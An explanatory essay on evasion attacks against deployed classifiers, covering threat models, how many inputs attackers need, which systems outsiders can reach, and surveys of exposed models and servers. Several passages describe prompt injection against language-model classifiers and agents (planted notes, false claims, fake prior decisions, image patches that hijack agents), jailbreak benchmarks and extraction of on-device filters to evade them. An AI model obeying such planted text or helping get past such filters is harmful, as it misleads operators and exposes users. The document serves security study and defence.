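# Adversarial examples against deployed classifiers: what the attacker must be able to submit, and how many systems allow it

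## What an evasion attack is and how its threat model is stated

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", a file "malicious" or "harmless", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a classifier already in use sort an input wrongly by changing the input, not the classifier. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it passes the filter has made one, and so has someone who puts stickers on a road sign so that a camera system misreads it.

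Developers train the classifiers discussed here on inputs whose correct category they already know. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs mostly match the known answers. This stage is called training time. The next stage, when the finished model is used on new inputs, is called test time, or deployment. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) use "test data" to mean whatever reaches the working system, not data the developers held back to evaluate the model.

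### The definition

Before a model can sort anything, software turns the input into a list of numbers, its features: the brightness of each pixel, say, or the count of each word. Write x for that list and f(x) for the category that the model outputs. An adversarial example is x + d, where d is a change such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit on it. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can change an animal classifier's output by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the new output would be correct. The limit stands in for whatever the attacker needs to preserve. With images, the attacker usually needs a person to still see the same object.

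The size of d can mean the largest change to any single feature, the straight-line distance between x and x + d, or the number of features that differ. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the largest single change, with a limit of 8/255 for small colour photographs, or about 3% of the brightness range. Its definition also compares f(x + d) with the correct category instead of with f(x). The two definitions agree whenever the classifier classifies x correctly.

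### A linear example

Suppose a malware detector uses 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.1 or -0.1. The detector multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and labels the file malicious if the total is above zero. One file scores 5.

An attacker who knows the weights now moves every feature by 0.06, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, so all 1,000 moves together lower it by 6, from 5 to −1, and the label changes to harmless.

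Each change had little effect on the score by itself. To push the score past zero by changing only one feature, the attacker would have to move that feature by more than 50. The direction of the changes matters just as much. If the attacker moved every feature by 0.06 but chose up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.2, so random noise of this size is nearly harmless.

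The general formula comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features, an average weight size of m and a limit of ε per feature, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The limit per feature stays put while n grows, so a model with enough inputs can be overturned by changes that are individually tiny. In their test on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate went from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by a quarter of its range. (That is a visible amount, though people can still read the digits.)

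Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They used this idea to build a fast attack called the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. The attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In their example for a large photograph classifier, ε matched the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record.

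Near-linearity may not explain the result. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found evidence against it. An ordinary image and its altered version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. The images that a standard network confidently labels "cat" spread over roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, whereas natural photographs of a single category occupy about 20. If "cat" fills nearly the whole space, then every picture of a dog is close to an image the network labels "cat". The linear sum is exact for linear models and a decent intuition for the rest, and the attacks work on deep networks whichever explanation is right.

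How well these attacks work depends on the limit and on the kind of input. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a digit classifier to 98.63% accuracy and attacked it with a version of the method that takes many small steps instead of one. Accuracy fell only to 97.58% with a limit of 0.02 per pixel, but to 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. They also tested a spam classifier for text messages with a few edits fixed in advance: zeros for the letter o, stray spaces, and a polite closing phrase. None of the edits made the classifier relabel a spam message as legitimate. Because the edits were not tuned against the model, the result is little guide to what a determined spammer could do, but it does illustrate that an edit has to change the input in a useful direction to evade a classifier.

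Below, "one altered input" means one submission, however many of its features the attacker changes. The malware file above was one input even though all 1,000 of its features were changed. The "one" in "one-pixel attack" refers instead to the number of features changed, since the attack alters a single pixel of an image. The attacker might still have to submit a great many trial images to find that pixel.

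### Poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack happens after training, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. For example, a spammer poisons a filter by getting mislabelled emails into its training data, which makes the filter worse for everyone.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model learns a hidden association, for instance that any image with a small yellow square in the corner belongs to a chosen category. The model behaves normally until someone submits an image with the square. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and deployment inputs. Evasion needs control of only the deployment input. It therefore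 looks like the easiest of the three to attempt from outside, since an outsider can rarely edit a company's training data but may well be able to send it an email.

### Goal, knowledge, capability

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities in a threat model. Whether an attack is easy depends on these assumptions.

The usual goal in evasion is an integrity violation, in which the system gets the attacker's input wrong but keeps running normally for everyone else. Any wrong category may be enough, or the attacker may need a particular one, as when a face recognition system must output a specific employee's name. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) points out that an input which only just crosses the boundary is a poor choice, because a slight adjustment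 of the threshold catches it. The paper's attacker instead looks for the most confidently misclassified input within the permitted distance. In the malware example, moving each feature by slightly more than 0.05 would have been enough. The extra 0.01 provides a margin, so the file, at −1, would still pass if the operator began to flag everything above −0.5.

The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can calculate the best direction exactly, as in the linear example. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may still be able to send probing queries, which are inputs meant only to learn from the answer, or prepare the altered input on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target (a transfer attack). "Gray-box" is the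 common label for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters.

White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mostly because they give a worst case. An attacker who knows nothing about the model is also somewhat unrealistic. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue this in *Wild Patterns* with the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. An attacker who pads the file with code that never executes will change nothing that the detector measures, however many times they try. So even a black-box attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the system uses. With images, everyone already knows that the features are pixels.

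Capability, the last part of the threat model, is what the attacker can alter and within what bounds. The formal limit ε approximates these bounds, often crudely. Biggio and colleagues studied malicious PDF files, where deleting content is not feasible, so their attacker could only add it. Capability also includes how many inputs the attacker may submit, which varies enormously across published attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the capabilities that evasion papers assume. Some attacks need massive numbers of queries, some need access to the model's internals, and some need only the ability to submit an input.

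### From spam filters to deep networks

Research on evasion attacks predates the deep-learning boom that made them famous, and the argument about how much attackers know is about as old. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game. Each change to an email has a cost, and the spammer gains something if the email gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter classify the email as innocent, and leaves the email alone if that cost exceeds the gain. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side fully knew the other's model and costs, though they conceded this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon called the assumption "unrealistic" and studied an attacker who must first learn about the classifier.

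In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could construct adversarial examples using a model's gradients, which show which way to push each feature. Biggio and colleagues did it for malware detectors and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did it for deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong category and searched for the smallest change that produced it. In one set of photographs, all the altered versions were classified as "ostrich". They also showed the linear example's effect of direction on real data. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes roughly a sixteenth as strong, but aimed at the model, reduced accuracy to zero.

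Models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after thirteen years of work on defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe published defences that stronger attacks later broke, including 13 that a single research group got around. The most dependable remedy, training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues reported on a standard image network whose accuracy fell from 94.78% on unaltered pictures to 0% under attack. One of the most robust networks in their comparison kept 71.07% accuracy under attack, but that figure is an upper bound, because other attacks might succeed where the ones they tried failed. These results come from benchmark models that sort tiny pictures into ten categories, so they do not establish how vulnerable a spam filter or an identity check is when a company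 runs it behind other safeguards.

### The argument for real-world risk

Getting from vulnerable models to endangered systems takes several further steps. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. One altered input, submitted while the classifier is in use, is the least that an evasion attack needs.
2. Many deployed systems take inputs that outsiders choose.
3. An attacker with little knowledge of the model can make such an input work.
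4. Fooling the model achieves the attacker's aim.
5. Attackers would choose this way over the others open to them.

Therefore, many deployed systems are at real risk from evasion attacks.

Grosse and colleagues write that evasion requires "at least one perturbed test sample", which is close to a definition. They add that nobody knew how many systems in practice allow an attacker to submit one, which is part of why they surveyed 271 practitioners. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an attack with an altered input can still fail.

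The remaining premises are empirical, and they must be true of the same systems. A phone app that identifies garden plants accepts photographs from anyone, but few people stand to gain from making it mislabel a plant. A bank's fraud detector is well worth fooling, but an outsider may get few attempts and little feedback. Even if many systems accept strangers' inputs and many are worth fooling, the overlap could be small.

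## What the requirement of one altered input assumes

Under premise 1, an attacker needs control over one input that the target model will process while in use, though partial control of that input can be enough. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on seven models that pick an answer from a fixed menu, such as which department should handle a complaint. The attacker could only add text to the end of one field, which an outsider would write anyway. The question, the menu and the rest of the record stayed the same. The added text made every model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer at least some of the time.

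The input also has to reach the model. If a blocklist discards an email before the spam classifier runs, the sender has not controlled an input to the classifier.

Controlling an input is also different from controlling its features. The attacker in the linear example set the features directly, but an attacker facing a real malware detector submits a file, and there may be no working file with the features the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods borrowed from image attacks produced infeasible inputs. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which altered rows of data directly, acknowledges that some of its altered rows may not correspond to valid network traffic. Digital images mostly avoid this problem because the pixels are the features and the attacker can set them directly. For other kinds of input, the requirement of "one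 altered input" assumes that an object with the required features exists and that the attacker can make it.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates this control from three things that discussions of evasion often group with it: knowledge of the model, access to its predictions, and permission to send more inputs. It lists altering inputs at deployment as one capability and submitting queries and receiving predictions as another, and it treats knowledge as a separate dimension.

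An attacker can have one kind of access without the others. Someone who emails a company controls an input to its spam filter and can send more, but usually doesn't learn what the filter decided. Someone who downloads an openly published model can know everything about it but may have no way to submit inputs to a bank that runs a copy. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.4% of practitioners said that outsiders could submit inputs to their system but had no access to its outputs, its parameters or its training data.

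All three make an attack easier, but seeing the answers and being allowed to send more inputs help much less separately than together. An attacker with a single submission can't use the answer to improve it, and one who never sees the answers has to guess every time, even with a thousand submissions.

### Deliveries and probing queries

A delivery, unlike a probing query, is a submission meant to do the harm. Every evasion attack includes at least one delivery, and many include no probing queries.

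Probing queries and deliveries can go to different machines. A malware author might buy an antivirus product, test files against it at home for a month, and then send one file to the victim. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of black-box attacks, describes an extreme case in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected area that hides the model's parameters but lets the attacker query it without limit. It also describes the opposite case, in which a malware author can't query the victim's detector before the real attempt. So the number of inputs a victim accepts from a stranger doesn't determine how many test queries the stranger can make first.

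In other systems, each query is also an attempt at delivery. For example, if a website publishes any image that its filter approves, the attack succeeds as soon as one altered image passes. The operator can see the failed attempts, because they happen on the system under attack.

Every evasion attack requires the attacker to submit at least one altered input. An attack that sends 5,000 probing queries before delivering that input still meets this minimum. Succeeding with only one input is a much stronger result, because the attacker does no probing on the target and the first delivery works.

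Some attacks succeed with only one altered input. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, added a short, fixed note to news articles that language models were sorting by topic. The attacker needed no queries to write it. On three general-purpose language models, the most effective note they tested at length produced the attacker's chosen topic for 99–100% of the articles that the model had not already assigned to that topic. On two models built for choosing among options, the same note worked on 74–75% of articles for one and 11–16% for the other. Birur and colleagues also tried fixed texts, with one call per attempt, and got average success rates from 6.3% to 33.1% depending on the model. These rates vary too much between targets for anyone to assume that a single submission will be enough.

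### What different attacks need

The kinds of attack differ mainly in what they need besides the delivery:

| Kind of attack | Knowledge needed | Probing queries to the target | Feedback from the target | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's design and parameters | None | None, since the attacker can run a copy | One, if the copy matches the deployed system |
| Transfer | A substitute model, or data to train one | None in the pure form | None | At least one, which may fail |
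| Universal perturbation | Sample inputs and a model to calculate on | None | None | At least one; the same change can be reused |
| Query-based | The input format | Usually many | Scores or the chosen category | One, often the last query |
| Hybrid | A substitute model | Usually fewer | Scores or the chosen category | One |
| Simple guesswork | A rough idea of what the system examines | None | None | At least one, often several |

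A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most images, so an attacker can calculate it once, before seeing the image it will be applied to. Vassilev and colleagues note that such changes also carry over between different network designs, so they can be used as transfer attacks. A hybrid attack starts from an example prepared on a substitute model and improves it with queries to the target. Guesswork means altering an image, for example by cropping, masking or blurring it, without calculating the change against any model.

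"Black-box" covers every row except the first, and sometimes guesswork isn't even counted as an attack on the model. To separate the assumptions hidden in the label, Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions:

- Query access: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input.
- Feedback: whether each answer contains only the top category, scores for the top few categories, or scores for all of them.
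- Data quality: whether the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data not at all, partly or completely.
- Data quantity: whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They also consider whether a ready-made model is available, because someone who downloads one benefits from its training data without collecting any.

An attacker either cannot query the classifier or can query it and receive one of three kinds of feedback, which gives four levels of access. With three levels of data quality and two of data quantity, there are 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them.

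Several of the empty combinations look realistic. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect images from the internet. Only one attack was designed for scores on the top few categories, which is what many commercial services return. Attacks without queries were by far most often studied with the attacker's data, or the data behind a downloaded model, closely matching the target's. This assumption favors the attacker, and success can fall considerably without it. A "black-box" attack that needs no queries may therefore still depend on data that an outsider is unlikely to have.

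All 24 combinations assume that the attacker can submit the altered input. None of the four dimensions covers how many inputs the attacker may submit or how much of each input the attacker can change. That makes sense for a review of image attacks, where the researcher typically controls every pixel, but both limits matter for a deployed system.

Researchers have gradually reduced the feedback they assume attackers get. According to Garcia, Chen and colleagues in *Less is More*, early attacks on deep networks used gradients, later ones used only the model's scores, and then came attacks that used only the top category. They call this last setting the weakest and most realistic threat model to date. It is realistic for a service that returns a category to anyone who asks, but an attacker who never gets an answer has even less to work with.

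### Repeated attempts

A published success rate often describes a single attempt. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can submit one prompt and see the response, but cannot follow up or access the model's internals. They sent harmful requests to eight language models, first plainly and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The study tests chatbots rather than classifiers, but it makes the same one-input assumption. The 18.65% is an average per prompt, and an attacker who could try several rewritings of the same request would do at least as well as with any one of them.

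How much better depends on how the attempts are related. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. With p = 0.01, the attacker succeeds less than 10% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. A limit of ten submissions would hold back the weaker attack but do little against the stronger one.

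Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average success rate of 20% could mean that attacks on every target succeed one time in five, or that attacks always succeed on one target in five and never on the rest. In the second case, ten attempts on a randomly chosen target still have only a 20% chance of producing at least one success.

The data from Yao and colleagues partly fit this pattern. They tried 15 different injected texts on each of 200 articles. On Jev 1.14, one of the two specialised models, 216 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If the attempts had been independent, roughly 135 articles would have been misclassified at least once. The actual number was 34, because many of the successes were on the same articles. The gap was much smaller on the general-purpose model gpt-6-luna, where 174 articles were misclassified at least once, compared with an expected 196 or so.

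Birur and colleagues got a similar result on Jev 1.14 with a different set of tasks. Their fixed texts succeeded 6.3% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 36 independent attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. Their search procedure could use up to 256 queries per target answer and adjust its text after each one, and it succeeded 31.6% of the time. The search stopped when it was no longer making progress, so a more persistent attacker might do better, but the formula still greatly overestimated the attacker's chance of success.

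The chance of success can also change between attempts. Sending an identical file to an unchanged detector normally gives the same answer, so repeating the attempt doesn't help. An attacker who sees the answers can learn from them, which raises p. The operator can also learn from the queries, and once the operator blocks the attacker, p is zero for every remaining attempt. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) studies defences that search incoming queries for signs of an attack in progress, and considers attackers who hide among harmless queries or spread their own over several accounts. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) assumes that attackers will try to use few queries because each one may add to the cost and the risk of detection.

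The formula works best when someone attacks many unrelated targets. With p = 0.01, a spammer who writes to a thousand companies with independent filters is almost certain to get through to at least one, although each company has only a 1% chance of receiving the email. If the companies all use the same filter, the attempts are not independent, and the email may get through to all of them or none.

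### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some attackers never see the classifier's verdict. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) studies an attacker who wants to disguise compiled code so that a classifier mistakes it for a different, chosen kind of function. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's design and can't query it, but can modify the source code of a harmless function and recompile it. This is evasion because the attacker controls an input and delivers it. Not seeing the verdict affects only the chance of success and the ability to correct a failure. A definition that required feedback would exclude this attacker and most spammers.

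Evasion and backdoor attacks both need an input at deployment, so control over an input isn't enough to identify an attack as evasion. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has also changed the model's training data.

The timing of an attack does not always show whether it is a backdoor or an evasion attack. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* studies models that receive labelled examples with each new case and learn from them without changing their parameters, so both attacks happen after deployment. They differ in which data the attacker changes. The backdoor attacker alters the labelled examples and then presents the trigger in a new row, whereas the evasion attacker alters only the row to be classified.

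Physical objects raise a problem of counting. Someone puts one sticker on a road sign, and a passing car's camera records it in dozens of frames. The classifier processes dozens of altered inputs, but the attacker has acted once, so it makes sense to count one delivery. The sticker has a harder job than a digital image, because it has to work across changes in distance, angle and lighting. (Attacks on digital video are different again, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish those that alter a few frames from those that alter all of them.)

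Whether the extra frames help the attacker depends on how the system combines them. Suppose the sticker fools the classifier in 20% of frames, independently, and the car's camera captures ten. If one wrong frame can cause the harm, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time. If the system goes by the majority and the attacker needs at least six wrong frames, the success rate falls to about 0.6%. Independence is unrealistic because neighbouring frames look alike, so the two figures would probably be closer together in practice, but the same sticker could still be a much more serious threat to some cars than to others.

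The most disputed case is text written to influence a language model used as a classifier. Security researchers call this prompt injection and usually treat it separately from evasion. Vassilev and colleagues place it among attacks on generative AI. When the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the model will read, they list the attacker's capability as "resource control", not control of testing data.

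There are decent reasons to treat injection separately from adversarial examples. Injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, whereas adversarial examples exploit a badly placed boundary between categories. The change to the input also needn't be small. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts a sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its original meaning and the model still misclassifies it, so a note asserting a false category doesn't qualify, because it adds meaning. The remedies differ too, since instructions can help a language model resist injection but can't tell an image classifier to ignore altered pixels. When Yao and colleagues marked the article as data and put explicit rules in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions, the success rate of their strongest note fell from nearly 100% to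 1–3% on the three general-purpose models.

However, instructions are hard to separate from ordinary misleading content. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) notes that planted text may contain no instruction at all, only a false claim meant to mislead the model. Defences that look for instructions would miss it. The simplest note in Yao and colleagues' study was a false claim of this kind, and it changed the general-purpose models' answers for 23–65% of articles. Birur and colleagues found that a command accompanied by a fake record of an earlier decision could succeed up to 57 times as often as the command alone. False claims don't always work, though. The forensic paper also cites a test in which comments asserting that code had passed an audit made no significant difference to eight code-review models. But if a false claim that gets an email past an old-fashioned spam filter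 counts as evasion, it would be odd to exclude the same claim because the filter is now a language model.

It therefore seems best to count injected text as evasion when the attacker changes only the input and the harm comes from a wrong category. For example, a human would still recognize a sports article with a planted note as a sports article, but the model files it under world news. If the same technique makes an AI assistant forward someone's private emails, the attack isn't evasion, because nothing has been misclassified. By this definition, a company that replaces its spam filter with a language model is still exposed to evasion attacks, and it may have made them possible for people who can write a persuasive sentence but can't calculate a gradient.

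## What counts as an input channel open to outsiders

Premise 2 is that many deployed systems take inputs that outsiders choose. An input channel is any route by which content an outsider chooses can reach the model while it is in use, and a system with at least one such channel is exposed. A web form built for strangers is an input channel, and so is a camera that happens to face the street.

A system is exposed if outsiders have the opportunity to deliver an altered input to it, even if the model is very hard to fool. The definition therefore includes a robust model behind a public website but excludes a fragile one in a locked laboratory.

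Open channels differ a lot in how much they help an attacker, depending on who can submit, whether the sender learns the classifier's output, and whether the input reaches the model unchanged. Software often resizes a photograph or strips the formatting from an email before the classifier runs, which may undo an attacker's carefully calculated change.

| Channel | Who can submit | Does the sender see the answer? | Does the input arrive unchanged? |
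|---|---|---|---|
| Public prediction interface | Anyone, or anyone who registers | Yes, often with scores | Mostly, apart from steps like resizing |
| Upload or message that a model screens | Anyone who can send or upload | Sometimes, indirectly | Often not, since software unpacks or converts it |
| Sensor in public space | Anyone who can get in front of it | Occasionally | No, since distance, angle and light alter it |
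| Public content that a system collects by itself | Anyone who can publish where it looks | Rarely | Depends on what the software extracts |
| Model inside an app or device | The device's owner, and others if their content reaches it | The owner can, a remote sender usually can't | Yes for an owner who runs the model directly |
| Internal system that staff feed | Staff, sometimes with content from outside | Staff only | Depends on whether staff copy or retype it |

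### From prediction services to internal systems

A public prediction interface most closely matches the setting of a typical black-box paper. Anyone can send an image to a company's labelling service and get back a label, usually with some scores. Probing the model looks much like normal use. If attackers make the service mislabel their own picture, the error mostly affects only them. The attack becomes serious when a business relies on the same model to check pictures that outsiders submit.

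Filters for spam, malware and forbidden images examine content on its way to someone else. The sender supplies the input and the operator gets the verdict, but the sender may be able to infer it. If a forum post never appears, a filter probably blocked it, and a spammer can open a mailbox at a large provider and see where test messages land. Delay makes the verdict harder to infer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as "invisible" to its users, partly because its output isn't immediate. If an account disappears two days after posting forty messages, its owner can't easily tell which message was responsible.

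In a remote identity check, the applicant sends a photograph of a passport and a picture of their face. They learn whether the application went through, but often not why. Some apps take the picture themselves, so applicants can't send a prepared file. Any adversarial alteration then has to be something the applicant wears or holds up.

An attacker can submit input to a sensor in public space by placing something in its view, without touching a computer. At a car park barrier that opens for registered number plates, the attacker can see immediately whether the system accepted the plate, while a surveillance camera gives the attacker no visible result.

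Some systems fetch their own inputs, as a search engine does when it decides which web pages are spam. Anyone can publish a page, though they can't make a particular system visit it. Agents built on language models have widened this channel because they take in web pages, documents and the output of other programs as they work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant instructions in this material without any direct control over the agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an altered patch in a desktop wallpaper or social media image that hijacks an agent when it captures the patch on screen during unrelated work. Hijacking an agent usually isn't evasion, but a job applicant could use the same channel to evade a program that sorts applicants after reading their personal websites.

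Some systems operated only by staff are closed to outsiders. For example, an outsider can't send anything to a model that predicts pump failures from a factory's own sensors. But staff often submit content they didn't choose. When an accounts clerk scans suppliers' invoices into a fraud classifier, each supplier controls an input to it. If the clerk instead types only the amount and date into a form, the supplier controls just those two values. That may still be enough for an attack, but the supplier can no longer hide anything in the pixels.

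### When customers are outsiders

A company may sell access to its classifier without opening it to the public. Whether its customers count as outsiders depends on how someone becomes one. If signing up takes a card number and five minutes, an attacker can be a customer by lunchtime, and it makes sense to call the system exposed. If every customer signs a negotiated contract after a background check, the channel is closed to most attackers, although a stolen password would open it. (The survey of 271 practitioners excludes clients from its "third parties", so its answers concern a narrower group.)

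Clients can also pass on other people's content. A bank that buys a fraud detector is the vendor's client, but the transactions it submits come from cardholders and people using stolen cards. The system would therefore be exposed to outsiders even if the vendor truthfully said that only vetted institutions have access.

### Models inside apps and devices

When a company ships a model inside a phone, everyone who owns the phone has a copy. An attacker can use their own copy to prepare an attack, but still needs a way to send input to the copy on someone else's phone.

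SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. The Google Messages app uses it to blur pictures in which it detects nudity, and the classifier runs on the phone for privacy. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) recovered the model from a phone, rebuilt it in a form that allows gradient calculations, and altered images so that the model misjudged them. The sender of a picture normally doesn't see whether the recipient's phone blurred it, but a sender with a copy of the model can test the picture beforehand. So an attacker who gets no answer from the target may still be able to use white-box knowledge against it, provided that the two copies match and the alteration survives the messaging network.

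Attackers can copy some models without being able to send them input. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found 320 model files on a virtual test device running Apple's iOS 26.1. Six were for filtering SMS messages and six for sorting mail, and strangers supply much of what these models process. Another 22 were for power management. A remote attacker who extracts a model that predicts when to finish charging can study its weights, but can't send a text message to change its input, which is another person's charging habits. An app on the same phone may have more access, since apps can pass some data to the system's models.

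Agyemang and colleagues rank the remote sender as the least capable attacker, below a malicious app and well below someone with full control of the device, but they think this attacker matters most for features like spam filtering. In their tests, adding invisible characters changed the label of 13 of 20 messages on one version of the SMS filter. But they had to use a stand-in for part of Apple's text processing, and the real software might treat those characters differently before they reach the model. The SMS filters also labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered, hand-written phishing messages "transactional", so an attacker might not need to add invisible characters.

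### Intrusion detectors: open to traffic, closed to queries

Network intrusion detectors are probably the best test of the definition. They monitor traffic on an organisation's network and alert its security team to signs of an attack. An intruder who sends traffic over that network controls some of the detector's input. But the alerts go to the security team, and outsiders cannot query the model.

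elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that this is one of several obstacles that keep such attacks from being practical. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers call these detectors "neither exposed nor queryable by outsiders". The disagreement with the definition above is mostly about the word "exposed". They are describing access to the model itself, which outsiders indeed lack. A detector that processes an attacker's packets still has an input channel, just one that gives no answers.

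The input also changes a great deal before it reaches the classifier. Software turns the packets of a connection into a row of statistics, such as the number of packets, the length of the longest packet and the average gap between packets, and the classifier uses only those. Suppose a connection has ten packets of 100 bytes, and the attacker adds 400 bytes of padding to one of them, wanting to change only the maximum packet length. The maximum rises from 100 bytes to 500, but the total also rises from 1,000 to 1,400 and the average from 100 to 140. If the classifier treats a larger maximum as a sign of harmless traffic and a larger total as a sign of an attack, the padding may achieve nothing.

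Some of the statistics describe the target machine's replies, which the attacker can't set. An outsider usually doesn't know which statistics the detector uses. The altered packets must also still work as an attack when they arrive, and elShehaby and Matrawy say published studies rarely check this.

They searched the literature from 2022 onwards for attacks that avoid these problems and found three approaches with some promise:

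- Add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the model. This can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect.
- Infer the detector's behaviour from side effects, such as response times and processor load. These also vary for unrelated reasons, and observing them takes a long time on a network where someone may notice.
- Train a substitute model on traffic captured from infected machines. The study they reviewed assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which they consider unrealistic.

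The attacker in the first approach works from an infected computer inside the organisation, but still counts as an outsider here because the organisation didn't choose to let them in.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested how quickly knowledge of a detector goes stale. They gave an attacker full knowledge of three detectors and let the attacker edit the statistics directly. The attacks did serious damage on the day the attacker obtained this knowledge. After one day's retraining, attacks based on the old knowledge left every detector above 90% accuracy, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. The test covered three days of one public dataset, and an update can also make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to handle correctly, so retraining is hardly a guarantee.

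None of this stops outsiders from submitting input, and elShehaby and Matrawy accept that the three approaches "could potentially be lethal" to detectors. A count of exposed systems should therefore include intrusion detectors, but a count of systems that outsiders can query should not.

### Counts of models in apps

Each published count covers one kind of channel, and most measure something slightly different from exposure. A widely cited figure for Android comes from a 2021 analysis of 46,753 apps by Sun and colleagues, who used a tool that detects machine-learning models and checks whether they are encrypted. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), they found that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and that 66% of the protected ones were still open to extraction. If both percentages apply to the same group of apps, an attacker could extract models from about 80% of the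 machine-learning apps.

*LLMAID* (2025) gives the first result as 41% of Android apps, but that can't be a share of all Android apps, because few contain a model. Another search that *LLMAID* summarises found 56,682 AI apps in an archive of 7,259,232, or less than 1%.

These studies counted models that someone can read or apps that use AI, and neither count shows how many systems accept input from outsiders. A photo app that adds cat ears to its owner's face may have an unprotected model but never process a stranger's picture. An attacker who extracted the model would learn how to make an adversarial example for it but would have nowhere useful to submit it.

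The newer figures from Apple's systems have the same limitation. In 2026 Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from system software and devices and classed 368 as having readable parameters. Many models appear more than once because Apple ships them on several platforms. Some of the 368 classifications also rest on weak evidence, because the check accepted samples in which every value was the same.

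### Counts of reachable servers

Internet scans come closer to measuring open channels, because they look for machines that respond to strangers. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected machines and, as of 20 April 2025, had found 320,102 services that matched one of 15 tools for running language models or building on them. Nearly half, 155,423, ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

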